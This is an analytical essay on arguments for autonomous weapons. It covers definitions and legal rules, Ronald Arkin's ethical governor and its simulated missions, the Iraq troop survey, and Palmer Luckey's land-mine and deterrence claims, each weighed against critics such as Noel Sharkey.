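# The moral case for autonomous weapons, from Ronald Arkin to Palmer Luckey

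## What autonomous weapons are and which rules apply to them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still build it, give it a task and send it out, but nobody picks the particular tank, ship or soldier that it hits. Most public argument is about whether states should ban these weapons. A smaller group holds that they could be morally better than what armies use now. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, set out that view in a 2009 book that compared robots with human soldiers. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, compares autonomous weapons with land mines and other crude weapons, and says that large numbers of autonomous weapons would stop wars from starting. The best-known opponent of autonomous weapons is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants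 a binding treaty.

### The definition and its edges

Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, put this definition before the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, one of its sharpest critics on this subject, were both already using it. For Heyns, the important element was the robot's "choice" of target and of lethal force. He put the word in quotation marks because he did not mean free will or moral agency. Such a robot has sensors, a processor that matches a response to what the sensors register, and a device, such as a gun, that carries out the response. People remain in what Heyns called the "wider loop", where they set the goals, switch the weapon on and perhaps switch it off, but they take no part when the software selects one vehicle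 rather than another as a target.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, gives the American definition. It includes weapons that an operator can monitor and override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. Heyns doubted that an override always keeps the human in the loop in practice, because a robot may act within nanoseconds, on data that the supervisor cannot realistically access.

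The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous weapons from "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A soldier who marks three tanks on a screen and lets a drone steer itself into them is using a semi-autonomous weapon. The same drone is an autonomous weapon if the soldier tells it to hit any tank of that model it finds in the valley.

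A remotely piloted drone of the kind the United States has flown for two decades is not an autonomous weapon, because a person watches the video, chooses the target and fires. This is true even if the aircraft flies and navigates by itself, since the distinction depends on who selects the target.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, as long as a person makes the selection. Edwards (2026), in the Newsweek report *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, applies this distinction to the AI targeting systems that armies have used in Ukraine and the Middle East. Under the US directive, a weapon system may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot, and still count as semi-autonomous. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that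 the software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Heyns's worry about overrides applies here too, because an operator who approves a long list of targets with no time to check them is only nominally making the selection.

Read literally, the definition also takes in some old weapons:

- A land mine explodes under whoever or whatever sets it off, and nobody chooses the victim.
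- A ship defence gun such as the American Phalanx can, in its automatic mode, detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for the crew.
- Some missiles that home on radar, such as the Israeli Harpy, circle over an area until they pick up a radar signal and then dive on its source.

It is unclear whether mines count as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon excludes them from its directive, and Heyns distinguished "autonomous" machines, which can work in open and changing surroundings, from "automatic" ones, which work in a structured and predictable setting. A pressure plate responds the same way to any sufficient weight, which looks more automatic than autonomous. The classification matters to Luckey's argument because, if mines are autonomous weapons, he is comparing autonomous weapons that have good sensors with ones that have almost none, and that comparison supports better sensors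 more directly than it supports autonomy.

Homing missiles can count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon classes a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification can thus depend as much on how the crew fires the missile as on how engineers built it, which is one reason definitions have caused so much trouble. International forums still have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls this lack of agreement a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons, but one that an update could close.

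### The law of war, with one example

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them as it does to rifles and bombs, and most of the debate is about three of its rules.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck full of artillery shells that stands beside a market. Under the rule of *distinction*, the commander may aim only at fighters and military objects, which include the truck but not the stalls or the shoppers. (Writers on robotics often call the ability to tell these apart "discrimination".) Under the rule of *proportionality*, the civilian harm the commander expects must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two, so two deaths might be acceptable if the truck supplies guns that are shelling a city, but excessive if it holds only a few crates. The duty to take *precautions*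 requires the commander to do what is feasible to check that the truck carries ammunition, to consider a smaller bomb or a later hour, and to call off the attack if a crowd gathers.

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon to destroy any ammunition truck in the district during the next three hours is still bound by the same rules, but has to apply them before launch, to trucks and streets that nobody has looked at yet. Distinction then depends largely on whether the sensors and software can tell an ammunition truck from a bread van. Proportionality is harder to hand over to a machine, because it means weighing civilian lives against military gain in a situation that may have changed since launch. Critics doubt that machines can do either well enough.

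The size of this problem depends a good deal on where the commander uses the weapon and for how long. Little can happen in ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea that the commander did not foresee, but much more can in three hours over a town. The Pentagon's directive reflects this by requiring a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

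### The moral argument in steps

The case for autonomous weapons comes in several versions, but most of it fits into this form:

1. Autonomous weapons would harm fewer civilians than a stated baseline, that is, than whatever would otherwise be used.
2. A weapon that harms fewer civilians than the alternative is permitted, or even required.
3. Having many such weapons deters war, because a would-be attacker expects to fail or to pay too much.

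Arkin makes the claim about civilian harm and draws the moral conclusion from it, but his case does not need the claim about deterrence. He compares robots with human soldiers, who get frightened, angry and tired. To keep robots within the law, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks those that break them. Luckey makes both claims and draws the moral conclusion, but he compares autonomous weapons with land mines, unguided bombs and other weapons that cannot sense what they are about to hit.

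The strength of the claim about civilian harm depends on what the weapon is compared with. An autonomous weapon could easily do better than a land mine and still do worse than a careful soldier, so accepting Luckey's comparison does not mean accepting Arkin's. It could also do better than the average soldier but worse than a soldier who uses AI to help identify targets and makes the final choice himself. If a commander orders an attack only because the weapon is cheap or safe, the right comparison is with no attack, which harms nobody.

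The US government also argues that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. Its working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, said autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". This baseline is close to Luckey's, because it compares autonomous weapons with other weapons rather than with human soldiers. *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a US paper of March 2018, had made a similar argument. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it argued that automated identification and tracking can let a weapon strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians nearby.

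The moral conclusion has some support in law. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to choose among the feasible means of attack with a view to minimising civilian harm. If an army had an autonomous weapon that would achieve the same objective with fewer civilian deaths, that duty would count in favour of using it. Heyns, who was not enthusiastic about these weapons, reported the argument that rejecting the technology altogether could amount to failing to protect life. The conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing else about the weapon rules it out. Many critics reject that premise because they think a machine should not have the power of life and death over people even if it meets the legal requirements, or that nobody could fairly be held responsible for unlawful killings by the weapon.

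The claim that autonomous weapons deter wars is separate from the claim that they reduce civilian harm during wars, and either could be true without the other. An autonomous weapon might prevent an invasion even if it spared no more civilians than older weapons, while one that was very good at telling civilians from combatants might make leaders more willing to fight.

### Where the rules stand

US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though news reports have often said it does. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, this means a person must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The person does not have to approve each shot. Many treaty supporters want a stricter standard,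 "meaningful human control," under which a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force.

The Department of Defense adds procedural requirements to this standard. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who tries to fool it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the review, but only if they target objects rather than people. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so it does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never firing.

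Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the directive's requirement of human judgment, but the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force in late March. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told a Senate hearing that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The senator questioning him had just pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

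President Trump ordered the update on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for yearly reviews after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the January 2023 text is still the one to use. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risk a rapid revision would pose to American troops and allies, and asked what would offset any cut in testing or in commanders' room for judgment. Congress may settle part of this. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June that would impose rules centred on human judgment and responsibility, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

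States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. In 2013 Heyns had asked for national moratoria and a high-level panel. States instead held informal talks from 2014 and moved to a formal group of government experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. At its March 2026 session, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law of war institute.

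The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should come next. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, called for countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a fixed time limit. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Only about 30 countries have demanded a total ban. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Human Rights Watch favours a similar plan, which would regulate other autonomous weapons.

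Russia and the United States opposed a binding treaty. The United States instead proposed five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding instrument. Edwards gives Washington's reasons: existing law already covers these weapons, states can update nonbinding rules faster as the technology changes, and a treaty would bind only the countries that ratify it. The last reason can support either side, since the countries most likely to stay out include some of those best able to build the weapons.

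States had also voted on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in October. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can veto a text there. That makes it the obvious alternative for treaty supporters if the CCW stalls, but its resolutions do not oblige states to give up a weapon. In Geneva, the delegates gave the experts two years to draft an instrument, a shorter timetable than the United States had proposed, and left undecided whether it would be legally binding.

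## Ronald Arkin's case: robots that obey the law of war better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin directed the robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where the US Army partly funded his work on how a robot might use lethal force within the law. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article drawn mostly from his 2009 book, summarizes his argument. He thinks robots could eventually break the law of war less often than human soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would then die, though he does not expect robots to behave perfectly. He also assumes that wars will continue and that armies will use autonomous robots to fight them.

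Arkin uses "ethical" in a narrow sense. A robot behaves ethically if it follows the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when troops in a particular operation may fire. It does not need a conscience, and he does not claim that it would have one.

### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better than soldiers, and he was still repeating them almost unchanged in 2017:

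1. A robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in the doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can hold its fire, and the army can accept its loss.
2. Robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls.
3. Robots have no anger or fear to cloud their judgment.
4. Robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this was partly why an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
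5. Software can combine information from many sources before firing, far faster than a person could.
6. A robot in a mixed team could watch how everyone behaves and report violations, and soldiers who know this might behave better.

The point about self-preservation is probably the strongest, because it requires no advance in artificial intelligence, but it does not require autonomy either. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone is also out of danger and can wait. A person can look at the pictures from a better sensor, and monitoring comrades requires a camera but not a gun. Only emotion, scenario fulfillment and speed are reasons to let the machine choose the target. On remote control, Arkin cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan, and he worries that people who kill from a great distance can pretend that their victims are not human.

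A robot's lack of emotion is also only a limited argument for using it in war, because a machine that does not panic still needs some way to identify whom to spare. When a Pentagon official praised robots for never getting hungry or afraid, Noel Sharkey (2012) answered in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the same is true of a land mine and of his washing machine. Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

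### What soldiers in Iraq said about themselves

Arkin's main evidence about human soldiers is a survey of American troops in Iraq. It comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The army had sent such teams since 2003 to study the mental health of its troops, but according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, this was the first to ask about ethics. The sample, as the Sun Journal reported, was 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. These are some of the results that Arkin quotes:

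| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

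Some of the figures are in doubt. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 44% of the same 1,320 soldiers would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, whereas Arkin's number implies 55%. It also puts needless damage to property at 13% and hitting or kicking at 6%. It is unclear why the numbers differ, but Arkin's do not make the soldiers look worse than the paper's do.

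Self-reports like these are decent evidence that misconduct went beyond a few notorious units, since soldiers had little reason to invent offences, but much weaker evidence of how common it was. Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, in *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, explain that each unit's own mental health staff gave out the questionnaires, which may have made some people cautious. *Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces*, a study of elite troops that also relied on questionnaires, warns that people misremember and may not want to admit, for example, to having killed a noncombatant. The Iraq survey also let soldiers decide what was "necessary". Many of its questions were about attitudes, and soldiers who say they would report misconduct do not always do so.

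A bigger problem for Arkin is that the survey's measure of mistreatment did not include killing. Civilians die in war because soldiers lose control, but also because soldiers make honest mistakes about targets and because commanders accept civilian deaths that the law permits. The survey does not show what share of deaths each cause accounts for. If most come from honest mistakes, a robot's ability to identify targets accurately matters much more than its lack of emotion.

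Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or taken part in killing noncombatants. He lists motives for killing civilians, from revenge and recklessness to genocide, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That seems right, but genocide and the punishment of whole populations are usually policies that leaders choose. A robot would help carry them out unless its rules prevented it, and leaders who want a massacre have a strong incentive to change those rules.

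Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war on a modern battlefield, even after training. Warner and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. In the winter of 2007–08, the leaders of a brigade in Iraq held 60- to 90-minute sessions with their own troops to discuss clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of a sample of 397 soldiers said they had damaged property needlessly. About three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample of 421 did. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, which could be chance. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may simply have given the answers they had recently been taught. Still, a robot that could obey the law of war better than the soldiers of 2006 might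 not obey it better than soldiers with better training.

They also found that combat intensity was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict mistreatment of noncombatants once they had allowed for combat. This does help Arkin, because it fits his view that modern war puts people in conditions they cannot cope with, and that the problem is not just a few disturbed individuals.

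### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the ethical governor in 2009, which they ran only in simulation. They took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the weapons themselves. It does not look for targets. It receives a proposed attack and then approves it, changes how the robot will carry it out, or blocks it, in the following order:

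1. The robot's controller proposes a lethal action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The robot's perception system gives the target a class, *p*, such as "combatant", and a certainty, *λ*. If *λ* is below a threshold, *τ*, which people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, although it can move to get a better view.
3. The governor turns the sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
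4. It compares these statements with its forbidding constraints. Some come from the law of war and stay in its long-term memory, while others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
5. It then checks the obligating constraints, which are orders to attack particular kinds of target. At least one must apply, or the robot does not fire.
6. Finally, it looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm.

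The prohibitions come first, so an order to attack cannot override them. The robot must also have an obligation to attack, which is stricter than a rule that permits attacks on any lawful target. For example, it can fly past an enemy tank in the open because it has no orders to attack tanks. If a target surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and the robot signals friendly troops to take a prisoner.

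The governor searches for the least harmful attack, starting with the most effective weapon on board. It goes through the positions from which that weapon could destroy the target, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

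"Too high" depends on a table. The mission settings give each target a level of military necessity from 1 to 5, and each level allows a certain amount of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

These values and the figures for the weapons were hypothetical. Against a small convoy, the prototype gave a chain gun a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20% and a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb 90%. The weapons would harm noncombatants within 1 foot, 20 feet and 2,000 feet, respectively.

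### The funeral and the taxi

Arkin's team described two simulated missions in detail. In each, an unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route over two kill zones, the only places where it could attack. The team made the aircraft's controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the ethical governor.

In the first mission, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and it has identified them with enough certainty. But the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and one constraint forbids attacking a target close to such a place. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint was responsible, and the aircraft continues its mission.

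In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan took the scenario from a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor made the same decision as the human commanders, so the scenario was an odd choice for demonstrating that robots could behave better than people.

In the second, harder mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy would not in itself break any prohibition, and the aircraft has orders to attack enemy convoys, so the governor searches for a suitable release point. It rejects points from which a GBU-12 bomb would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, and points from which it would damage the apartment building, because the target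 is not important enough to justify it. It then finds a point from which the bomb should hit the convoy and leave both buildings standing. No available point removes the danger to civilians completely, and the people in the taxi may die, but the governor allows the attack.

An attack like this can be lawful, and the governor treats what is lawful as ethical. But the result depends on the necessity level, a number that somebody chose before take-off. At level 1, the risk to the taxi would have ruled the attack out.

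The two missions show that the program applies its rules as intended. But Arkin assumed that the robot could identify its targets accurately, and the simulated aircraft was given the correct identities of the enemy convoy and the taxi. The missions therefore do not show that a robot could apply the rules as intended over a real town.

### The operator's part

Critics ask who would be to blame for an unlawful killing. In response, Arkin's team wrote a second program, the responsibility advisor, which makes a person accept responsibility before the robot leaves. The operator logs in, and the program checks that he has permission and when he last had training. He picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. He reads the mission's obligations one at a time, with relevant past cases, and accepts each of them, then does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since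 his training. Finally, he types his name to take responsibility for the mission.

The operator can also overrule the governor. He can stop an attack immediately and on his own, but to make the robot fire when the governor has refused, he needs a second person, ideally his superior. He also has to read and acknowledge every rule he is about to break, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that forces the robot to fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

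In their very limited test of the advisor, a member of the team played a new user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. They left it to later experiments to determine whether real operators would think about these screens or click through them, as people do with software licences.

### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Sharkey's main objection is that the governor has no sensors of its own and depends on information from systems that other people have yet to develop. It could not by itself tell a tank from "a granny in a wheelchair". He thinks better cameras would not be enough, because programmers need a definition of a civilian that a computer can apply, and the law does not provide one. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense, and the 1977 protocol to the conventions defines civilians only as people who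 are not combatants.

Sharkey makes a similar point about proportionality. The easy problem, as he calls it, is choosing the bomb and the angle that will kill the fewest people, and the US military already had software for it. With such software, an attack near a school might kill fifty children instead of two hundred. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander can do. The governor does not really solve this problem, since people have to fill in the table and set the level of necessity.

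Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. Another part of Arkin's design contains a variable called "guilt" that goes up each time the system registers a violation. When it passes a limit, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more honest name. He has a point, because a politician could take words like "guilt" and "humane" to mean that the machine has moral judgment. He goes too far, though, when he says that the governor had no inference engine. The prototype had a simple one, which is how it got from "near a cultural landmark" to "do not fire", but it had no way of checking whether its premises were true.

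Arkin accepts much of this. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he calls his work "baby-steps" and says it is far from anything an army could use. The problems he lists as unsolved include telling combatants from noncombatants and recognising people who are out of the fight. He presents the claim that robots could outperform soldiers as a research hypothesis, and argues that declaring it impossible does not make it so, since supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars were once declared impossible too. He adds that a robot would need only enough moral ability for a narrow kind of mission, not all of a person's.

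Arkin and Sharkey mostly agreed about what the technology could do at the time, and disagreed about what to expect from it. Arkin's examples show only that sceptics are sometimes wrong. But Sharkey's forecast was too pessimistic. In 2012 he thought machines might be capable of some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. By 2018 the Pentagon was working on AI to pick out objects in drone video, though recognising a truck is still far from knowing whether its driver is a fighter.

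### A moratorium with conditions

Arkin did not want armies to use these weapons yet. In 2013 he supported the moratorium that Heyns had just proposed, and Arkin (2015), writing in a computing magazine, again called for a pause in development and deployment. He argued that a ban would be premature because it could end the research before anyone knew whether the weapons would save civilians. He pointed out that Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, had itself called using precision-guided bombs in cities a moral imperative. He also doubted that a ban would work, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. That doubt applies to a moratorium too, and Arkin admitted that a moratorium was hard to imagine unless the weapons clearly broke the law.

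Arkin has said that he would accept a ban if the goal of reducing civilian casualties proved unreachable. But he added that if AI researchers declared it unreachable, he would take them to be saying that AI in general is unattainable. This does not follow, because a very intelligent system might still lack the information it needs to tell a farmer from a guerrilla.

The 2015 article also sets conditions for using the weapons, if research ever justifies it:

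- Armies should use them only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone.
- They belong in high-intensity wars between states, where they are less likely to meet civilians, and not in counterinsurgency.
- They should work alongside soldiers and not replace them.
- People must be able to override them while they are operating.

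These conditions make the proposal safer but weaken the humanitarian case for it. Arkin's survey is about soldiers who were fighting insurgents in Iraq, and his conditions would keep robots out of that kind of war. The robots would mostly fight where there are fewer civilians to protect. Clearing rooms is also a strange mission to include, since civilians may be living in them. For conflicts like Iraq, software that gives human soldiers ethical advice while they make the decisions may be more useful, though Arkin suggests it only in passing.

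In a chapter for a collection published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA 2017), Arkin wrote that battlefield use of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away", which would mean 2027 at the earliest. The latest statement on weapons that he lists among his publications seems to be *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, from October 2019. He wrote it with six others, including Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, computer scientists who have campaigned against autonomous weapons.

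### From the laboratory to the US government

Arkin also took his case to diplomats. Before a UN session in Geneva where he was due to debate a British computer scientist, he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he abhorred warfare and believed properly designed robots could reduce civilian casualties. A similar argument later became part of American policy. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the CCW's group of experts, lists four ways the technology could protect civilians besides more accurate targeting: weapons that destroy or disarm themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of civilians, better predictions of a weapon's effects, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence.

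The paper's point about self-defence is close to Arkin's about self-preservation. Troops under fire have little time to check what they are shooting at. A robot that scouts ahead, or a gun that shoots down incoming mortar shells, gives them longer to decide. The paper does not cite Arkin, so he may not have influenced it.

Many of its examples are not autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them. One is the handful of laser-guided bombs that destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years. This is a good argument for guided bombs, but people chose the target. The CBU-105, a bomb that releases smaller munitions with sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles, is closer to the Pentagon's definition.

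The United States said that states should encourage the technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it, whereas Arkin wanted a moratorium until research had shown that the weapons would protect civilians. The United States also did not say that robots would behave better than soldiers, and it proposed nothing like an ethical governor.

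## Anduril's case: smarter than a land mine, and numerous enough to deter

Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril in 2017, after selling his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook. Anduril makes drones, unmanned submarines and other military equipment, along with Lattice, the software that connects them. Luckey makes his moral case in talks and interviews, so it is looser than Arkin's.

### The mine and the school bus

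At Pepperdine University in autumn 2024, Luckey complained that America's adversaries like to ask whether everyone can agree that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. He replied by asking "where's the moral high ground" in a land mine that cannot distinguish a bus full of children from a Russian tank. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* excerpts the TechCrunch story containing the remark.

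Luckey repeated the land mine comparison at the TED conference in April 2025. In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) called refusing technology that could lead to better results "an abdication of responsibility". In December he argued without the comparison, telling Fox News Sunday that killing is "too morally fraught" an area not to use the best technology available, as Thubron reports in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. He saw "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets an army say that no robot ever makes the decision to kill.

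That last version is hard to disagree with if "inferior" means "kills more civilians", but the best technology might still be the same sensors with a person making the decision.

Anduril has been more cautious than its founder. After the Pepperdine talk, its spokesperson Shannon Prior told TechCrunch that Luckey did not mean that anyone should program robots to kill people on their own, and that he was worried about "bad people using bad AI". His later statements are difficult to read that way. He answered "I love killer robots" when the TED interviewer mentioned people who think nobody should build them.

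Trae Stephens, another co-founder, had said in 2023 that Anduril's technology made it possible to keep "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" for all decisions that could involve lethal force. According to Prior, Stephens meant only that someone is accountable, not that a human should always make the call, though most listeners would take the phrase to mean that a person approves each attack. Luckey similarly told the TED audience to ask of each weapon whether people are taking responsibility for the use of force. These remarks leave open whether the responsible person is the commander, the operator or an engineer at Anduril. Arkin's software at least required a particular operator to accept responsibility before launch.

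### Old weapons and jammed radios

Luckey also thinks it is too late to object to autonomy as such. He says people who want to prevent autonomous weapons are really asking to get rid of ones that already exist. He points out that armies have used missiles that home on radar since before the Vietnam War, and that the Aegis system on American destroyers can lock on and fire by itself.

This is a decent reply to the minority of treaty supporters who want to ban every autonomous weapon. But the older weapons mostly attack radars and incoming missiles, which are much easier to identify than a military truck on a public road.

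Luckey argues against relying on a person to control each weapon by radio, because a large war would involve too many weapons for each to have its own operator, and because an enemy who breaks the radio link disables the weapon. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anduril, similarly imagines a war in which China uses AI weapons while the Americans have to "press the button every time it fires".

These are good objections to flying every drone by hand. They are weaker against semi-autonomous weapons, because one operator could mark targets for several drones while the radio works. Such a force would lose some attacks, especially where jamming starts before anyone has seen the target, and in a big war this could matter a lot. But this military disadvantage does not show that removing the operator would protect civilians.

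### How much the sensor helps

Luckey is right that a mine that can recognise tanks is better than one that cannot, but how much better depends on the traffic that passes it.

Suppose one vehicle in 200 on a road is military. A mine beside the road has a sensor that detects 99% of military vehicles and wrongly fires on 1% of civilian ones, and it stays armed until it hits something. For every 200 vehicles, the sensor would on average target 0.99 military vehicles and 1.99 civilian ones (1% of 199). The first vehicle the mine hits is therefore civilian about 67% of the time (1.99 ÷ 2.98). A mine with no sensor destroys the first vehicle that passes, which is civilian 99.5% of the time.

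The sensor makes few mistakes, but there are so many civilian vehicles that most of the victims are still civilians. An army could also cancel the improvement by laying only about 1.5 times as many mines (99.5 ÷ 67), which it might well do if it thought the new ones were safe.

Luckey's argument is stronger under other assumptions. On a road near the front where half the vehicles are military, the first vehicle hit by a mine with a sensor would be civilian only 1% of the time, compared with 50% for a mine without one. How long the mine stays armed also matters, because a mine with a sensor lets most traffic pass. If it switched off after ten vehicles on the original road, it would hit a civilian vehicle only about 9% of the time, although it would usually hit nothing.

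A fairer test would compare the mine with other things an army could do with the same sensor. Suppose that a soldier watches the road through a camera and fires the mine by wire. The sensor alerts him to about three vehicles in every 200, and he rejects nine out of ten false alarms while approving every real target. (These numbers are invented too.)

| On the original road | Chance that the first vehicle hit is civilian |
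|---|---|
| Mine with no sensor | 99.5% |
| Mine with a sensor | 67% |
| Mine with a sensor, fired by a soldier | 17% |
| No mine | No vehicle hit |

Luckey's objection that an enemy can jam human control does not apply to a mine controlled by wire, but his point about numbers still applies, since one soldier cannot watch hundreds of mines. And if a commander would mine a busy road only with mines that have sensors, then the sensors lead to more civilian deaths, however well they work.

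Luckey's other example is a Chinese destroyer. In an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded in May, he said that nobody could mistake one for a fishing boat after looking at its heat, outline, radio emissions and wake, and that he would bet his life on every detection. This is plausible, but a destroyer is about the easiest case he could have chosen. It is harder to tell a truck carrying soldiers from one carrying vegetables, because the two can look the same.

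### Enough weapons to prevent a war

Luckey's TED talk opened with an imagined Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Missiles destroy air bases and command centres, American warships sink, and the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days. Taiwan falls within weeks. Later in the talk he retold the story with autonomous drones that American allies have already stationed in the region. The drones launch within seconds and intercept bombers and cruise missiles. Unmanned submarines and AI-piloted fighters attack the invasion force, and no Chinese soldier reaches the shore.

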